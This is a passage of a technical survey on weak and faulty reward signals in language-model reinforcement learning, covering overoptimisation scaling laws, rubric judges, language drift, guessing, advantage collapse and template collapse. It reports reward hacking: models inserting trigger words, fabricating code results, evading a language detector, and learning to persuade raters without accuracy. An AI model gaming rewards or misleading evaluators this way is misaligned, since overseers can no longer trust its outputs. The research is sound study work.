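Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias (towards long or flattering answers, for example) and $\epsilon$ is random noise. If the noise outweighs any real differences between rollouts, the updates have no consistent direction. In reward hacking, the bias differs consistently between rollouts, and training increases it while real quality stays flat or falls. Sampling more rollouts averages out the noise but not the bias, which the model then learns more efficiently.

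### Random errors and consistent errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error using sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer can always be calculated. With a perfect checker, the two models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. When the checker made a moderate number of random mistakes, training took longer but ended at a similar accuracy.

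Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", OLMo3-7B put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy stalled below that of the clean run. When it was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. To explain the difference, they calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to the rollouts containing it. This is positive if those rollouts tend to be better than the others for the same prompt. Among phrases that the model already used often, rewarding those with a positive value usually led to a plateau, and rewarding those with a negative value led to collapse.

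The checker's error rate did not reliably predict how much harm it did. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer mistakes.

Another faulty checker rejected correct answers written in English. Accuracy recovered after a delay, but Qwen had learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. An accuracy curve would show only a slow start, even though someone who reads only English could no longer use Qwen's answers.

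*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, finds the same broad pattern, but adds that random errors can also lower final accuracy when a run has a fixed budget and a KL penalty.

### How quality rises and then falls

Consistent errors may do little harm at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the harm grows as training continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against those, and tracked the large reward model's score as the "true" quality. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose, peaked and then fell, a decline the researchers call overoptimisation.

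They measured optimisation by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ were three times $\beta$, quality would peak at $d=7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55. The gain would fall to zero at a divergence of about 403, and beyond that the model would be worse than the original.

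Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't raise the true score at a given distance from that point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise alone doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose the measured score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then corresponds, on average, to $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ extra points of true quality. This ratio is positive, so average quality keeps rising with the score, at half the rate if the variances are equal. A fall requires noise with a different distribution, or errors that favour particular behaviour.

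An inaccurate reward doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that adds the same constant to every answer's true score, so every score is wrong but the answers are still ranked correctly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the curve's rise and fall.

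Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p=1$, the most generous case, 100,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most $4.9\sigma$, and a million can support $5.4\sigma$. With 100,000 comparisons, a divergence beyond about 12 can't raise this limit, but it gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The law fitted experiments with best-of-$n$ and a related method closely. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain, so a team shouldn't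 take 12 as a safe limit for a training run.

### Judges that grade open questions

Medical and scientific questions often have no answer that a program can check, so many teams have a judge model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Models overoptimise these rewards too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to separate medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%.

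On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the decline. Randomly omitting 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

Even with an accurate judge, training can make answers worse if the rubric leaves out qualities that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual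 correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the rubric weights, but their result is still strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make answers to ordinary questions worse, even when those questions are the target task and the judge applies its criteria accurately.

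Reward hacking can also stop the reward from distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. In one model after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight answers earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so their rubric scores no longer differed. A team that looked only at the end of such a run might conclude that the reward had been too weak from the start. Checking how much scores varied earlier in the run can show whether it was.

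### A run that ended in random numbers

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes a small run that went wrong almost at once. Its author trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, with the reward

$$r=-|20-\text{length in characters}|$$

Suppose four summaries have 40, 60, 80 and 100 characters. Their rewards are −20, −40, −60 and −80, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages clearly separate the summaries, but only by length. Twenty random digits would earn the maximum reward of 0, the same as a perfect 20-character summary.

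Before it had seen 1% of the training data, the model began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers instead of learning that shortcut. Qwen's tokeniser gives each digit its own token, so a completion made only of digits would have 256 characters and a reward of −236. Because all eight completions in each group were the same length, every advantage was zero and the reward could no longer correct the model's behaviour.

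Random numbers at full length score far worse than an ordinary short summary, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking, despite the post's title. While lengths still varied, the reward favoured shorter completions. The reward therefore explains why the summaries could lose their content, but not why they became longer. An unstable update is a more likely cause, though the post doesn't test this.

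The KL curve could also mislead someone reading the logs. Divergence rose during the collapse. Once the advantages were zero, only the KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) still affected the weights, and the logged divergence fell to about 0.05 while the reward stayed flat. The training library reports divergence per token, so 0.05 is about 13 over a 256-token completion. After the first few digits, the original model would probably expect more digits too, so most of the later tokens add little to the average. The average can therefore be low even when the original model would almost never have written the opening.

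### Unreadable reasoning and unreadable answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and RLVR usually scores only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what this does to the reasoning. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

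where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is an idealised distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write.

They prove that increasing a reward for correct answers puts no limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of texts. These results describe how much drift training permits and don't predict that a typical run will drift.

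The experiments suggest that drift depends on how new the task is to the model. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics with a variant of GRPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they showed part of each chain of thought, without the question, to three other small models and checked whether those models could predict the final answer. In the table, a negative score means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. The original accuracy counts a correct first or last answer, because the base models often went on to answer further questions of their own.

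| Model | Original accuracy (%) | After RLVR (%) | Readability compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3 | 12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. One Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Models from different Llama runs also had more trouble processing one another's output after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, so the runs had probably diverged.

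Three models and one dataset are too few to separate the effect of the task's newness from other differences between model families. The comparison is also with models trained on clear written solutions, not with the original models, so some of the gap may come from supervised fine-tuning making reasoning unusually easy to follow.

Sullivan and Koller claim that preventing drift must reduce performance. They prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. But drift in this theorem can come entirely from the final answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the words people use. If the model is right with probability 0.999, its drift is 0.37. At 0.999999, the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, though its reasoning hasn't changed.

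Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that if a model reached right answers through reasoning that people would write for wrong ones, the meaning of the words must have changed. However, on a problem that people usually get wrong, a correct argument in plain English would also count as drift, because people rarely write one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning lowers reward, and no experiment in the paper tests whether it does. The best evidence they cite for a tradeoff is that rewarding DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly lowered its performance.

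Reasoning can also be readable but too vague to be useful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks. On 17 of them, another model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning. On 19, cutting the reasoning short came to have less effect on the model's own answer. Where both measures ended up very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Rewarding useful reasoning alongside correct answers fixed much of this without lowering accuracy.

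Bad reasoning makes a model harder to monitor, but a user who sees only a clear final answer may not notice the problem. A team should therefore score the reasoning and the final answer separately for coherence. Drift may also reach visible answers. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Their experiments don't show whether RLVR causes that style.

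### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Rewards for correct answers can also make a model's final answers less truthful. If every training question has an answer, "I don't know" always earns 0, the same as a mistake. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, so the model learns to always guess.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO, then tested them on questions with no answer, such as a word problem missing a crucial number. Training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. In a second set of runs, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

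| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | Qwen, 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | Llama, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused (%) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused (%) | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| School mathematics, correct (%) | 90 | 85 | 83 | 79 |

The remedy works because refusing now sometimes earns more reward than answering. If the model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability $q$, and would answer it correctly with probability $p$ otherwise, refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$. With $p=0.5$, refusing is better once $q$ is above one third. The habit of refusing carried over from mathematics to factual questions, but accuracy fell by a few points. The reward still never favours admitting ignorance when a question has an answer, so a model that doesn't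 know who invented the electric kettle does best by guessing. The damage would not show up at all in a test set with only answerable questions.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model false facts it made up. In a correct rollout, GRPO raises the probability of every token, including any false statements in the reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models on factual questions, collected false statements from correct rollouts, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. Over the rest of training, the models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the false statement. For false statements about questions that weren't in training, the rise was only 0.17 points.

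Retracting a statement made almost no difference. If a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracted the claim and then answered the question correctly, the update still reinforced the sentence about Arizona. The effect was stronger on harder questions, possibly because GRPO gives a correct rollout a larger advantage when few others succeed. Adding a small KL penalty reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

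When "None of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the update. The true fact wasn't among the other options, so these tests don't show that the models came to prefer the false statement to the truth. The models did assign the false statements a higher probability when given the original questions, but Atmakuru and Goyal didn't measure how often the models repeated those statements in ordinary answers.

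### When the reward model could not see the passage

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll re-examined the paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

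The reward model therefore couldn't check which answer was correct, but it could still give plausible arguments higher scores. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a fluent argument and 0.3 to a clumsy one, and a group contains one of each for the correct answer and one of each for the wrong answer. The fluent arguments get an advantage of +1 and the clumsy ones −1, so the average advantage is zero for both answers. This reward would look healthy in the training log, because scores vary within each group and the average rises, but it strongly favours style and carries almost no information about which answer is correct.

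When Fluri and colleagues repeated the original training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, regardless of the story. The starting checkpoint already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, so some of this habit predated reinforcement learning. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and improved the prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

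Fluri and colleagues also ran the new setup with the story cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the reward hacking in the original setup. The newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference, but they didn't test those separately. They didn't repeat the experiments with human judges either. Their results therefore cast doubt on the original paper's explanation, but don't show that its models failed to mislead people.

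The reward model in the original setup couldn't check the answers, so more rollouts or easier questions wouldn't have fixed the problem. A team can test for this fault before training by giving the reward model pairs of equally fluent answers, one right and one wrong, with exactly the input it will receive during the run. If it scores the right answer higher only about half the time, training on its scores can't make the model more accurate, however much the scores vary.

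## What a weak reward signal is and what it does to a model

A reward signal is weak when it gives the optimiser little information about which rollouts are better. The rewards may rarely differ within a group of rollouts, as when a model fails every attempt at a hard problem. They may differ for reasons unrelated to quality, as when a checker makes random mistakes or a judge isn't given the passage the answer is about. Or they may differ for good reasons but affect the weights less than other terms in the loss, such as an entropy bonus. Easier problems help in the first case, a better checker in the second, and smaller coefficients on the other terms in the third.

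### How often a group carries any signal

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and a group contains $g$ independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^g$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^g$. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO learns only from mixed groups, so the chance that a group is useful is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^g-(1-p)^g$$

The expected variance of the rewards follows in two steps. If $K$ rollouts succeed, the variance within the group is $(K/g)(1-K/g)$. $K$ has mean $gp$ and variance $gp(1-p)$, so averaging over $K$ gives

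$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{g}\Big(1-\frac{K}{g}\Big)\right]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{g}=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts | Expected variance, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 0.0087 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 0.079 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 100% | 0.219 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 0.0087 |

Problems that are too easy are as uninformative as problems that are too hard. Reward variance matters most for versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. In versions that do, the squared advantages average 1 in any group with both correct and incorrect answers, so the chance of getting such a group is a better guide to the strength of the signal.

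These formulas apply to one problem at a time, so average accuracy can be misleading. If a model always solves half of its training problems and never solves the other half, its accuracy is 50%, but none of its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

### Counting uniform groups during training

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure how common uniform groups are. Their "advantage collapse rate" is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below $10^{-6}$. They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem. The average rate ranged from 45% for the smallest model to 28% for the largest.

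They had chosen problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time. By the formula above, at most 6% of groups should have been uniform, but the measured rate was 40%, and in most of those groups every rollout failed. The success rates during training must have been much more extreme than 30% to 50%. A team should therefore count uniform groups during the run rather than rely on difficulty labels.

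He and colleagues tested whether the rate predicts results by varying model size, problem difficulty and group size across 245 configurations. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH-500 and accounted for 62% of its variation. On the fitted line, final accuracy is about 12 points lower at a rate of 0.6 than at 0.2. The correlation probably overstates how well the rate would predict results for a single model, because larger models tend to have fewer uniform groups and are also better at mathematics for other reasons.

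In the same experiments, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 31.8% to 58.6%, but its accuracy on the easier school problems of GSM8K fell from 80.2% to 49.8%. All six models got worse on GSM8K, while their scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by only about half a point. The GSM8K losses could be real damage, or the original models may have been tested in a more favourable format. A team that compared its trained models only with each other would miss these losses.

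A remedy from He and colleagues adds made-up rewards to a uniform group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. If all eight rollouts fail, the made-up rewards are slightly above zero, so all eight receive a negative advantage. If all eight succeed, all eight receive a positive advantage. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for ordinary GRPO and 67.1% for dropping uniform groups. Replacing uniform groups with new ones scored 68.3% but needed 1.8 times as many rollouts. The made-up rewards let uniform groups change the weights, but they don't indicate which of eight wrong answers was closest to being right.

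### Too much supervised training beforehand

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with little variation in its answers for reinforcement learning to use. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 worked problems for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight rollouts per problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, more supervised training raised single-attempt accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered the best pass@10 that GRPO reached, from 0.806 to 0.481. The most accurate checkpoint was therefore the worst one to train further. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B showed no such reversal, and GRPO never lowered its pass@10.

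Aphale and Liu explain the difference with a threshold success rate, 0.083 for groups of eight, below which they say the GRPO gradient vanishes. This overstates the effect, because at 0.083 only half of all groups contain no correct rollout, since $(1-0.083)^8=0.5$, and nearly all the others still provide a gradient. In the Qwen run, the success rate was 0.020 by step 200, and the loss of gradient was much more severe, with about 85% of groups providing none.

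The threshold also doesn't explain why the heavily trained checkpoints failed, since they were the most accurate ones when reinforcement learning began. They more likely failed because they had lost most of their entropy. A model that writes nearly the same program every time will either always pass or always fail a given problem, so the rewards within each group are uniform even if the model's average accuracy is good. Consistent with this, pass@10 after GRPO had a rank correlation of 0.69 with entropy before GRPO, and −0.75 with initial accuracy. Both entropy and initial accuracy changed with the amount of supervised training, so 15 results aren't enough to tell which one mattered.

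Aphale and Liu raised pass@10 from 0.553 to 0.643 when they chose the checkpoint by entropy instead of taking the most heavily trained one. Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, rescued the heavily trained checkpoints during reinforcement learning.

### Problems that vary but are not learned

Mixed groups don't guarantee learning either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studies hard mathematics problems, defined as those a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. It calls a problem unlearnable if training produced at least one correct rollout for it but the final model still solved it less than 10% of the time. The table shows the share of hard problems in each category. To reduce noise, the paper counts a problem as learned or unlearnable only if three separate runs agreed, so the rows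 don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

One correct rollout in a whole run is very little evidence to learn from, so Chen and colleagues tested whether more would help. They stored earlier successes and replayed them, so that each problem always had one correct and seven incorrect rollouts. Still, only the learnable problems improved. Groups of 64 rollouts, looser clipping and removing the KL penalty didn't eliminate this difference either.

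The reasoning in the correct rollouts was often wrong. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a region in which no coordinate could be negative. It described the region as a flat square with some negative coordinates, took one eighth of the square's area without a good reason, and arrived at the right answer, 32. In such cases the reward separates lucky rollouts from unlucky ones, so the group contains both correct and incorrect answers but provides little information about how to solve the problem. Gradient updates from correct rollouts on unlearnable problems also had little in common with updates from other problems, as expected if the successes were accidental.

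But luck can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source also failed to close the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent these problems badly, and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. Training on similar problems and subproblems that GPT-5 wrote helped very little, even though the models learned the subproblems easily. The models were small, so a larger one might not have the same difficulty. A large share of mixed groups rules out uniform rewards as the cause of a disappointing run, but it doesn't show that the rewards were informative.

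### Whether a weak signal can do harm

A weak reward signal can't damage a model trained with GRPO if all the rollouts in each group get the same reward and the loss has no other terms, because every advantage is then zero. This doesn't hold for PPO, whose baseline comes from a second network. If that network predicts a reward of 0.5 and all the rollouts fail, they all receive negative advantages.

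Other terms can also change the weights when the reward doesn't. An entropy bonus pushes the policy to spread its probability over more tokens, and in a uniform group no reward opposes it. After a long stretch without reward signal, even a small gradient from this bonus can produce steps of nearly normal size, because common optimisers such as AdamW divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. A KL penalty is less worrying because it has no gradient while the policy matches the original model, and it pulls the policy back once it has moved. Weight decay is usually too small to matter. With the learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and decay coefficient of 0.01 that He and colleagues used, it shrinks each weight by about 0.0005% over 500 steps.

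Noisy rewards are more dangerous because they produce advantages that have nothing to do with quality. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-v2*, an early draft of *RAGEN-2*, calculate how far such updates carry the weights. If each of $T$ steps has learning rate $\eta$ and an independent random gradient with mean zero and expected squared length $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\eta^2\,T\,v$$

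When steps are random, the typical distance the weights move grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 400 steps move them about 20 times as far as one step. Steps in a consistent direction would move them 400 times as far. Even so, nothing prevents random steps from changing weights that other abilities need.

GRPO amplifies small amounts of noise when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose a group contains two equally good answers, and a judge scores them 0.70 and 0.71. Their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. The collapse rate defined by He and colleagues would count this group as healthy because its rewards differ.

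Rare successes are risky too, because the reward signal is least reliable on problems that rarely provide one. Suppose a model solves 1% of attempts at a hard problem and the checker mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong answers. About half of the rewarded rollouts are then wrong. In groups of eight, each of them is usually the only rewarded rollout in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx+2.65$. If the model solved the problem half the time, only about 1% of the rollouts rewarded by the same checker would be wrong.

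### What errors in the checker do

Random checker errors weaken the reward by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. On average, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J$ was 0.50.

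Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Without errors, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was higher in that run (0.4 compared with 0.2), so $J$ alone doesn't predict how a given model will respond.

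The effect of reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single rollouts. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The formulas above suggest a reason. If every rollout in a group fails, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect. If each reward is instead reversed with a probability of 10%, a group of eight failures has a 57% chance of containing a false success, which then receives a large positive advantage.

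A checker does more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model trained with a checker at $J=0.3$ scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With a perfect checker, the model scored 20.8.

Noise in the reward can also damage abilities outside the target task. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with an unreliable checker, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. This is the most direct evidence in the synthesis that a poor reward can harm general question answering. But some of the checker errors in these experiments depended on the format of the answer, so the model could have learned an answer format that scored poorly on the science test.

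The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results each come from a single run.

### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case, in *RAGEN-2*, that a weak reward signal can itself degrade a model. They trained models to act over several turns in environments such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. Most runs used Qwen2.5-3B, with 16 attempts at each of 8 starting prompts per training step. Over time, the models' reasoning stayed fluent and varied but depended less and less on the situation. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. A question-answering model with the same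 fault might open every answer with some version of "Let me weigh the options and pick the safest one", whatever the question.

Entropy doesn't detect this problem. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Training logs usually track $H(Z\mid X)$, the entropy of the reasoning for a given input. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Suppose a model gets questions A and B equally often, and answers A with text 1 or 2 and B with text 3 or 4, using each text half the time. Its entropy per question and its mutual information are both 0.69 nats. If it starts answering both questions with text 1 or 2, again half the time each, the entropy is still 0.69 but the mutual information drops to zero.

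Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate the probability the model assigns to it after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it should be most probable after its own prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces for which this is true, and it falls to chance under complete template collapse (12.5% with 8 prompts). The method resembles pairing a canned reply with the wrong question, but it needs no judge.

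The mutual information estimates fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. It was therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but still a weak predictor. Checking the output format would not have revealed the problem, because some runs had low mutual information despite nearly perfect formatting.

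#### The signal-to-noise explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose rewards vary little. They split each update into a useful signal, noise from random sampling and the environment, and the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus. The first two make up the task gradient, whose size has an upper limit:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid X=x)}$$

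where $R$ is the reward and $C$ depends on how sensitive the policy is to its weights. When the variance is small, so is the task gradient. The KL and entropy terms don't shrink with it. On this account they come to dominate the update and push the reasoning towards text that suits any input.

The measurements in *RAGEN-v2* support part of this explanation. *RAGEN-v2* sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. But the plots show the KL and entropy gradient on an axis that ends at 0.1, while the axis for the task gradient runs to 24 for PPO and 9 for GRPO. According to the caption, substantial task gradients remained even where the variance was close to zero. If so, the KL and entropy terms were probably too small to dominate, and noise in the task gradient is a likelier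 cause.

The KL penalty is an especially doubtful cause. The draft proves that a policy with a small enough KL divergence from the original model must have similar mutual information between inputs and reasoning. If the original model's reasoning depends on the input, the penalty should help preserve that dependence. An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause because it can make the reasoning for each input more varied without making the reasoning for different inputs more distinct.

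#### Training only on informative prompts

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose skipping prompts with little reward variance. At each step, they rank the prompts by variance and keep the top ones until these account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the model trains only on the first three, which make up 9 of the total 10. The table shows the highest success rates reached with and without this filter.

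| Model and algorithm | Sokoban, no filter (%) | Sokoban, filter (%) | FrozenLake, no filter (%) | FrozenLake, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 | 28.9 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 | 21.1 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 | 11.7 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 | 47.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4 | 43.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 |

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. The gains on Sokoban from skipping low-variance prompts are evidence that updates on those prompts harm the model, because skipping updates that did nothing would save time but wouldn't be expected to improve the model this much. The gains aren't proof, because filtering also gives the remaining prompts more weight. In one comparison with 128 attempts per step, success on Sokoban with 8 prompts was 15.6% without the filter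 and 23.6% with it. Using 128 different prompts with one attempt each also reached 23.6%, without any filter.

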